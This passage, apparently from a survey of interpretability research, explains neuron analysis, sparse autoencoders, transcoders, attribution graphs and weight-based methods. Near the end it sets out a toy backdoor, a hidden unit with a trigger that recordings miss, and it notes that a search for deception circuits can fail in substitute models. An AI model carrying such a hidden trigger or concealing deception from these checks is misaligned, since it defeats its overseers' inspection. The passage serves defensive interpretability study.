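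These circuits are faithful in a fairly demanding sense, because they consist of the model's own parts and its behaviour depends on them. But listing 200 neurons doesn't explain what each one means. The paper comes closer to doing so with a two-step task, which goes from a city to its state and then from the state to its capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that corresponded to particular steps, such as city to state, and they could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

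### The same count over all kinds of text

A model might use few neurons for a narrow task like verb agreement but many for everything else. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) asked in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* how many neurons a model needs for text in general. The paper, which Cammarata wrote with four others, presents the detailed evidence behind his essay.

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Alibaba's open mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons, called experts. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to 0. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%, so the strongest activations accounted for nearly all of the neurons' effect on the predictions.

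inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, challenged this figure two and a half weeks later. The model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire had left it untouched. With those neurons included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, but the model still needs 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% limit.

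inneratom-ai then applied that limit to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary models, without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs for each token still went up:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
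|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a short explanation, but it is not evidence that the neurons lack meanings. Someone trying to explain everything that affects one token in the largest Gemma 3 model might have to read 286,000 neurons, even if each had a perfect label. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 because they asked a narrower question, why the model preferred one verb form to another, and held everything else at its average. The second premise could be true of large models even if the fourth, which requires brevity, fails for all but narrow questions.

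Another of inneratom-ai's objections does concern meaning. Neurons in experts look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, they looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, with no access to the router, sorted the tokens into groups. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. If a router sent only legal vocabulary to one expert, a neuron there might seem to be about contracts because it never received a word about cooking. That label would still be right for every token the neuron receives, which is good enough by Jacovi and Goldberg's graded standard, but it would describe the router and the neuron together. inneratom-ai had not run this test on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and invited Goodfire's researchers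 to point out mistakes.

### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata's best-known estimate, from preliminary audits of another Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of poles do one main job, apart from minor related ones. Roughly 7% combine two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

These are percentages of poles, so a neuron that does one thing when its activation is positive and something quite different when it is negative can count as two successes. Such a neuron can still be interpreted, because the sign shows which job applies. But "90% of poles have one main job" is a weaker claim than "90% of neurons have one meaning", and retellings of the essay can easily turn the first into the second.

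Cammarata acknowledges how much the figure depends on what he counts as one thing and how weak an activation he includes. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to people connected with him and to MAGA hats. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to the technology of the time. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations also seemed unrelated but turned out to come just before the word "boat", which the software had missed because it looked only at earlier words.

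Tigges and colleagues tried to make the count of a neuron's meanings depend less on human judgment about what belongs together. They traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later neurons used its output, then grouped its firings by these connections. They call each group a mode. Two passages about different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both, and a single subject can involve more than one mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for instance, fires mainly on text about Colorado and has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

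They also tested whether short descriptions of neurons, which AI agents wrote after running experiments, could be used to predict the neurons' behavior. Given only a description, a model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random passages rarely mention any particular topic. The description "Colorado" would do well even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's ski resorts, since few random passages mention the state.

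In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues simulated the neuron token by token. They switched it off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back the activations that the description predicted. In the range of strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that the best possible repair of this kind could undo. For example, if switching the neuron off raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible repair removed 0.08 of this, the description would remove about 0.058. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A description that matched a neuron's usual context but missed what triggered it would be a poor guide to writing such text.

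All of these results are best for strong activations, which the descriptions predict more accurately than weak ones. Strong activations also matter more, because neurons in this model have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range of values. The weak activations remain largely undescribed and account for the 2.9% rise in loss. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that the results may depend on which texts Goodfire used.

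### The neuron that adds "John"

A neuron's effect is separate from what activates it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the two in 12 models by measuring the angle between a neuron's input weights and its output weights. A neuron that detects a direction in the residual stream can strengthen it by adding more of the same direction or weaken it by adding the opposite. Strengthening neurons dominated the early-middle layers, while later layers tended more towards weakening. If the input and output directions are at right angles, the neuron responds to one thing and contributes another, so a description of what activates it may not reveal its effect.

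Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a striking case in Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron in layer 28 responds to a prompt about a password-cracking program and to another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks as arbitrary as the neuron for cats and cars. But the program is called John the Ripper, the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name. (The neuron's activation is negative in these cases, so it adds the reverse of its output vector, and it is this reversed vector that stands for "John".)

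The example shows why "this neuron has one meaning" can be true or false depending on what someone intends by it:

| Claim | The "John" neuron |
|---|---|
| It fires for one kind of input | False: computer security and scripture |
| It has one effect | True in both cases: it makes "John" more likely |
| It has one job in each context | True: it supplies the program's name in one and the author's in the other |

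A neuron could also have two effects but only one that matters in each context. Suppose its output vector raised the scores of both "honey" and "audit". In a passage about bees, only the push towards "honey" would matter, because "audit" had no real chance of coming next. In a passage about tax, only the push towards "audit" would matter. The vector alone would look like a mixture, even though the neuron would make a single, sensible contribution in each passage.

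The older studies mostly tested whether a neuron fires for one kind of input, and many of their results on this question still hold. Tigges and colleagues, with their modes, came closest to testing what function a neuron serves. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons' effects, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron may still contribute one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

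An ART category meets all of these standards by design. If two separate groups of patients both tend to stay in hospital for a long time, the network uses two categories. The "John" neuron covers two cases that ART would put in separate categories. This uses one fewer unit, but a reader who wants to know why the model wrote "John" must still find out which route led to that output.

Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the model's output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt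 this average, and they built a version that mostly discards them. Such noise could hide a neuron's second concept or make a false one appear. The 1% figure also applies best to what people can name, because the lens gives its readings as words and may miss a contribution that has no word of its own, such as one that only prepares a calculation in a later layer.

Besides using the lens, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which removes another old objection, that each layer might use its own code. They also confirmed that facts are spread across neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. An explanation of how a model recalls one fact will therefore be a list of readable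 contributions from many neurons rather than a single neuron that holds the answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to help find hidden behaviour in models.

### Where superposition might remain

Most neurons could have a meaning even if a network uses superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a model that is using its full capacity, but not in the MLP neurons. Her main reasons are that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs the compression much more, because every layer has to pass its results through the same stream but has its own neurons. She also doubts that correcting the errors would be worth the network resources it would use.

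The example of three features stored in two numbers shows how both halves of her view can be true. Here the two stored activations stand for the residual stream, and the three units that read A, B and C stand for neurons. The stream is in superposition, so neither of its numbers means anything alone. Yet each neuron responds to only one feature, because ReLU sets the −0.5 to zero. Whether a researcher finds interpretable units in this network therefore depends on whether they study the stream or the neurons.

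Linsefors currently believes this but does not claim to have proved it. If she is right, the four 2026 studies conflict less with the older work on superposition than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests. Researchers can read neurons one at a time but would need another method for the residual stream that connects them.

### The quarrel over the conclusion

The sharpest criticism of Cammarata's essay, as reported in *Media Monitor*, was about how much follows from it. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic picture, since by his estimate researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly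 changed the state of the field.

Potts made his remark before the November papers appeared. Tigges and colleagues have since supplied measurements, and Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar view of neurons using a different model and method. Given these findings and the January study from Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, "hunch" is too harsh a word for the claim that neurons are useful units of analysis. The 90% figure is less well supported because it rests on Cammarata's own preliminary audits. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study to test it, but its published results concern the number of neurons, not their labels.

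Hilton's objection is harder to answer by adding more labels. His figure of 0.01% and Cammarata's of 90% could both be right, because Hilton is talking about how a model works and Cammarata about what its separate parts are for. Cammarata has replied that some readers took his claims too far, that the good news is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

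Combinations of units matter even in the network with nine weights. The labels for h1 and h2 are both correct, but neither describes the function the network computes, "exactly one", which comes from the weights that connect the two units to the output.

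## Explaining a model's activations with a second, learned model

A large model has too many possible combinations of activations for people to search by hand, so researchers who gave up on interpreting single neurons train a second network to find useful combinations. This method also works on the residual stream, which has no neurons and where superposition seems most likely. But people then label parts of the second network, and they need further evidence to show that those parts describe the original model.

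### Rewriting a state as a sum

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one point in a model and rewrites them as a sum:

activations ≈ bias + s1·d1 + s2·d2 + s3·d3 + …

Each d is a feature's direction, a list of numbers that is as long as the list of activations and stays fixed after training. The bias is another fixed list of the same length. Each s is a feature's strength for the current input. The autoencoder computes the strengths from the activations, and nearly all the strengths are 0. There are usually many more features than activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features to rewrite 2,304 activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

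Training looks for directions and strengths that keep a cost low, averaged over many inputs:

cost = error² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The error is the distance between the real activations and the rewritten ones, and the engineer chooses λ. In the earlier example of three features stored in two numbers, A was (1, 0), B was (−0.5, 0.87) and C was (−0.5, −0.87). The activations (0.5, 0.87) equal A + B, but they also equal 2A + 2B + C, because the three directions add up to zero. Both versions have zero error, but the strengths add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours A + B, the combination actually present.

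The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. Suppose a single feature has a true strength of 1 and the autoencoder assigns it a strength of s. The loss is (1 − s)² for the error plus λs for using the feature, and the total is lowest at s = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the assigned strength is 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 is set to zero. A higher λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Newer designs avoid the shrinkage by keeping only the k strongest features, but someone still has to choose k. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that values from 32 to 150 are common.

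A more serious problem is that the training loss favors short descriptions whether or not they match what the model represents. If A and B usually occur together, the autoencoder can learn a single direction, (0.5, 0.87), for the pair. Using one feature with a strength of 1 instead of two halves the penalty. Barez and colleagues describe a related fault in real autoencoders, called feature absorption. A feature for words that start with S may stay at 0 for the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" also encodes its first letter. Anyone who used the S feature as a detector would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented that letter.

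Korznikov and colleagues measured how often autoencoders find the right features by building artificial activations from 3,200 known features. As in real models, a few features were common and most were rare. All four autoencoder designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the best recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that produced the activations.

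### Imitating a layer

An autoencoder describes a state but not the computation that produced it. It might show that a feature for Texas is present after a certain layer without showing what in the layer's input caused it. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output, again with few active features. Its training loss has the same form as the autoencoder's, except that the error compares the transcoder's output with the layer's. Each feature has input weights, which determine when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds to the result. A transcoder is in effect a wider version of the layer with fewer units active at once.

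*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single feature can represent a signal that the model passes through several layers. The transcoder trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active for each token.

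Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives what the team calls a replacement model. To study one prompt, they make it match the original exactly. They copy the original's attention patterns, which set how much information each token takes from earlier ones, along with the factors that rescale activations between layers. They also add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer. Then they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the output. The strength of each link is

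link = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

A feature's total input is the sum of the links into it. If a feature for Dallas has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for Texas, it contributes 1.5 to the Texas feature's input. The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links, so a program removes the least influential parts, and researchers group similar features by hand.

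### From Dallas to Austin

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion study to *Circuit Tracing*, used an attribution graph to find out. After grouping, its main links were these:

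| From | To |
|---|---|
| "Dallas", with some help from "state" | "Texas" |
| "capital" | "say a capital" |
| "Texas" and "say a capital" | "say Austin" |
| "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin" | the output "Austin" |
| "Dallas" | "say Austin", without going through "Texas" |

According to the graph, the two-step route runs alongside a shortcut, so both guesses were partly right. The labels are simplifications. The "Texas" group contains several features for narrower subjects, such as the state's law and government, and no single feature in it means just "Texas". One feature in the "say Austin" group is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but the team labelled it by its effect on the output. The neuron that adds "John" can also be understood only by its effect on the output.

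Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. After fixing the labels and groups, they suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to minus twice their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" also switched off "Texas" but left "say a capital" mostly intact. The most likely next words became other state capitals, with Albany and Sacramento each at a probability of about a third. When they suppressed "say a capital", the most likely next word became "Texas".

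In the most telling test, the team replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, in the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones at twice their usual strength. The model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. Features for Georgia led to "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire led to "Constantinople", although places outside the United States needed eight times the usual strength. If the answer had been purely memorised, changing the state should not have produced the matching capital.

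### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas prompt was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic's researchers also reported that understanding one graph took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

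Many graphs fail because of the errors that the team adds back at each layer. Each error appears as a node with outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one can't trace it any further. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was about 22%, measured relative to the size of the layers' outputs.

Another limitation of copying the attention patterns is that it leaves them unexplained. A graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model fetched it from there. This matters when the question is how the model chose where to look. Ameisen and colleagues had a small model complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after its first letter, N. The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, even though the model had to take the N into account. They suspect that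 the word acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, and their method cannot show that effect.

A graph also covers only one prompt. Researchers from five organisations have since repeated the work on open models, and their joint report, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares the graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not, by itself, how it adds numbers in general. Other work suggests that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Transcoders split this structure into many features that resemble entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of digits. Each entry may be right for its own sums, but a reader could go through all of them and still miss the general method.

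### A description of the wrong network

The central objection to all this is that the features and links belong to a substitute. Two networks can give the same outputs by different means, and the nine-weight network shows how the training objective can favour the wrong one. Suppose someone trains a transcoder to reproduce its output, and the transcoder learns two features:

f1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

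output = f1 + f2

This transcoder gives the right answer in all four cases. It is also sparser than the original, since its activations over those cases total 2, compared with 5 for h1 and h2. But it works the way the student wrongly said the original did, with one unit for each check. If both inputs are 0.5, the original outputs 1, with h1 at 1 and h2 at 0, while the transcoder outputs 0, with both features at 0.

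With large models, even the outputs often differ. Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model for a small 18-layer language model without adding the errors back, and it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases. The version used for the graphs always matches, but only because the team adds the errors back, which would make any account of a network match. In Gauderis and colleagues' terms, these errors are corrections, and a graph dominated by them explains little.

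The loss is easy to see in an image generator. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of circuit tracing in diffusion models, replaced all 32 MLP layers of the generator FLUX.1 with transcoders. The new pictures kept the original composition and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. Those transcoders might therefore help explain why a dog is on the left but not why its fur looks wet.

Cross-layer features may hide steps in the original model's computation. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, single-layer transcoders gave a path of seven features in a row, all about Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But Ameisen and colleagues also noticed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer graph doesn't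 show this interaction. If it also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model reaches the answer.

For safety work, the objection matters most when a search finds nothing. Barez and colleagues point out that if researchers find no circuit for deception in a substitute model, the original may still have one. The team could test the positive claim in the Dallas graph by changing the original model, but researchers who find no circuit have nothing to change.

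### Features in a network that has learned nothing

People usually judge autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations and by how well short descriptions fit their features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these measures depend on the model having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on passages that activated the feature. It then used the description to predict whether the feature activated on marked tokens in a passage.

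In many settings, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The scores were closest in the larger models. To check the test itself, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model a new random list of numbers each time a word appeared, even if the word had appeared before. The scores fell to about chance.

That check suggests that an autoencoder can pick out the word "Tuesday" even in a random network because the word enters as the same list of numbers every time, and random arithmetic can preserve enough of that pattern. The description "active on the word 'Tuesday'" is then true and easy to confirm, but it does not describe anything the network learned. A high average score therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned to compute.

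The result does not show that the features of trained models are equally trivial. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words each feature responded to. In trained models, but not in random networks, the features of later layers were less tied to single words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. The usual scores do not detect this difference, but better measures might. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared several measures on image data that people had labelled with concepts. Scores on some of the newer measures fell sharply for untrained autoencoders and random activations, in one case almost to zero.

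Korznikov and colleagues instead tested partly random autoencoders on a trained language model. In one version the directions stayed at their random starting values, in another they could move only a limited distance from those values, and in a third the weights that compute the strengths stayed random. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on how well their descriptions fit, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a test of whether single features track known concepts. Each version was still partly trained, so the results are weaker evidence against trained autoencoders than similar scores from wholly random ones would be. But it is hard to argue from these scores that the learned directions are the model's own, because random ones do nearly as well.

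### The reply from experiments on the original

The best defence of attribution graphs rests on intervention tests like the one with California, not on these scores. A random network could never pass that test, because it has no answer about Dallas to change. Lindsey and colleagues report similar results for other behaviours. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line about a starving rabbit. In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead. In a related test, they changed features at different points in the text to make the line end in "green", which worked only at the line break. They had expected the model to improvise its rhymes, so they learned something from the graph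 that they would not otherwise have looked for.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the links more broadly by switching features off in the original model and comparing the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted and actual effects were in exactly the same order. When they made the same change in both the original and the corrected replacement model, the results were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. So the evidence is fairly good for single links and for the few chains tested from end to end, but weaker for long chains that haven't been tested this way.

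Some of the apparent agreement comes from the method. During an intervention, Lindsey and colleagues hold the model's layers fixed up to a chosen point, so any effects before that point must agree with the graph's direct links. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answers.

Even when changing a feature changes the model's answer, the feature may not be the right unit for describing the computation. On a test of editing facts by changing features, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A successful edit shows that a direction affects the output, but many other directions might do the same. I think this is less of a problem for the Dallas experiment than for most, because its conclusion is about a step in the computation. The model uses something about the state to choose the capital, and that would still be true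 if a different set of features described the state.

### Where the methods stand in late 2026

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are still widely used, but researchers have become more careful about what they conclude from them. Barez and colleagues recommend checking a transcoder's fidelity on the particular model and task before drawing strong conclusions. They found only a few further applications of cross-layer transcoders and attribute this to the difficulty of training and using them. The number of weights in these transcoders grows with the square of the number of layers in the model, and a set for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 takes about 3,800 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

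Smaller models are more manageable. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, trained a cross-layer transcoder for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters in 17 hours on eight chips. The resulting graphs traced about 80% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features, and errors accounted for the rest. Replacing every layer at once remains difficult. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that in image-recognition models, replacing the last few layers with transcoders barely affected performance, but replacing every layer for every part of the image reduced it.

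Autoencoders have also performed poorly as detectors. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared methods for finding quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models. It left autoencoders out of its main results because their output on prompts unrelated to the quirk was too noisy to contain much useful signal.

The most direct challenge comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input weights and output direction. In the later layers, these copies typically made up about half of all feature activations, and 83% in the largest Gemma 3 model. They also tended to reappear in transcoders retrained from a different random start. The remaining features varied more from run to run and poorly matched how the real layer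 responds to small changes in its input.

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons made a worse substitute than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first, when they kept only the most active neurons in each layer. But after they added a small learned correction to each layer's output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders. The transcoders still reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately, so part of what they reconstruct must have little effect on the model's predictions.

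Transcoders still do better than neurons on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and looked for units that respond to each one. For 76% of them, the passage that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero, though it reached 20% in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons. Neurons are now a reasonable place to start when explaining a late step in a model's answer, but a search for a rare phrase, or for anything in the early layers, may still require a transcoder.

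## What the weights alone can show

Features and attribution graphs describe what a model does with the inputs that researchers gave it. Some other input might use a part of the network that has never been active. Suppose someone adds a third unit to the nine-weight network and gives it a weight of 100 to the output:

h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2)

The inputs should be 0 or 1, so their sum never exceeds 2 and h3 is 0 in every row of the table. Recordings of its activation would suggest that it does nothing. But if x1 is 1.5 and x2 is 1, h3 is 0.5 and adds 50 to the output. Security researchers call a hidden behaviour like this a backdoor if someone planted it on purpose, and they call the input that sets it off the trigger. Recordings show the behaviour only if somebody happens to try the trigger, but anyone who looks at the weights will wonder why one of them is 100.

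Weights and architecture together determine a network's behaviour on every possible input. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) therefore asks why researchers don't train a program to turn weights into interpretations. Olah's comparison with computer code suggests that this would be difficult because weights mean little without the activations they connect. In one small network, though, the weights revealed most of the interpretation.

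### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

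It turned out to work rather like a clock. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. Going past a full turn leads back to the same place, which takes care of the remainder. A cosine and a sine give the position on the circle, so the network converts the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where

w = 2πk/113

The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the circle goes round as a rises from 0 to 113. This network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It does the same with b and then combines the two numbers using standard identities from trigonometry:

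cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The products on the right change with every input, so the attention and MLP layers have to compute them afresh each time. Another identity then gives a score to each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For any one answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as the weights leading to that output. The last step needs only multiplication by these weights and addition.

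If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. The angle is then zero or a whole number of turns, and the cosine is 1, the highest value it can have. Every wrong answer scores less, but with a single frequency the gap can be tiny. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high is off by 112/113 of a turn, which is almost a full turn, and it scores 0.998. Adding up the five frequencies separates the two answers:

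| Frequency k | Right answer | Answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others, but all the waves still peak together at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

### Which evidence came from where

Nanda and colleagues could see both ends of this calculation in the weights. At the input end, each number has its own list of 128 weights. The team used a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence up into waves, to analyze how these weights vary as the number rises from 0 to 112. Arbitrary weights would have needed all 56 possible frequencies, but these had only six substantial ones, five of which the later layers used. At the output end, the weights from the neurons to the 113 answers consisted almost entirely of ten patterns,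 a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the total size.

The multiplication in the middle was harder to see, so the team examined activations. Particular combinations of neurons followed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93–98% of the variation. Of the 512 neurons, 433 followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

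The team could run all 12,769 input pairs, which isn't feasible for a language model, so the usual objection that nobody has tried every input doesn't apply to these activations. But this means that the best-known success in reading weights also relied on a complete set of activations.

Ablations then tested whether the network really depends on the waves. The original network's loss was about 0.00000024.

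| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 3% higher |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the neurons' combined output | 50% lower |
| Remove only those ten patterns | Rises to 5.27, worse than random guessing |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the answer scores | 70% lower |

Two of these simplified networks did better than the real one, apparently because the parts that the explanation leaves out were making the answers slightly worse. The explanation therefore describes an idealised version of the network. It is still about as faithful as one could expect by Jacovi and Goldberg's graded standard, since the network is useless without the parts the explanation includes.

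The network memorised its training examples early on, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the data before suddenly rising, a pattern known as grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much earlier versions of the network relied on them. They found that the circuit had been forming steadily between passes 1,400 and 9,400, which tests of the output had missed because accuracy on new pairs hardly moved during that time.

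The work took a great deal of manual effort, and it helped that mathematicians had long known the identities the network uses. For most of what a language model does, nobody has a formula to look for. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also notes that a change in training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

### Splitting the weights into parts

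Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find the parts of a network without knowing beforehand what they are. It splits the weights themselves into a sum. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, and one of their test cases closely resembles the earlier example of three features stored in two numbers. The weights that do the storing look like this:

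| | from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| first number | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| second number | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The table can be split into three parts, each with one of the columns and zeros everywhere else. These parts add up to the original table. If an input contains only feature A, the network needs only the first part, because the weights in the other two get multiplied by 0. Standard ways of splitting up a table can't produce this split, because they give at most as many parts as the table has rows, which here is two.

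Braun and colleagues require that the parts add up to the real weights, that each input need as few parts as possible, and that each part be as simple as possible. The first requirement responds to the main objection to transcoders, that they describe a substitute network. Any set of weights can be split in endless ways that meet this requirement, so the other two have to pick out a useful split.

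The method did well on three small networks whose correct parts the researchers already knew. One was a larger version of the table above, with 40 features stored in 10 numbers. The parts it found pointed in almost exactly the right directions, although their weights were about 6% too small. Another network computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so the functions had to share neurons. The method found a part for each function, and removing unrelated parts barely affected the output. Some parts also contained a bit of a second function, and this was more common in the third network, where the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

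Every part in this version was as big as the whole network, so a hundred parts took up a hundred times the memory. Users also had to guess how many parts a typical input would need. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) fixed both problems. Each of its parts belongs to a single layer's table of weights, responds to one combination of incoming activations and produces one pattern of outgoing ones. The columns in the example are parts of this kind. For each input, a second, learned model assigns every part an importance, g, between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and checks that the output stays the same.

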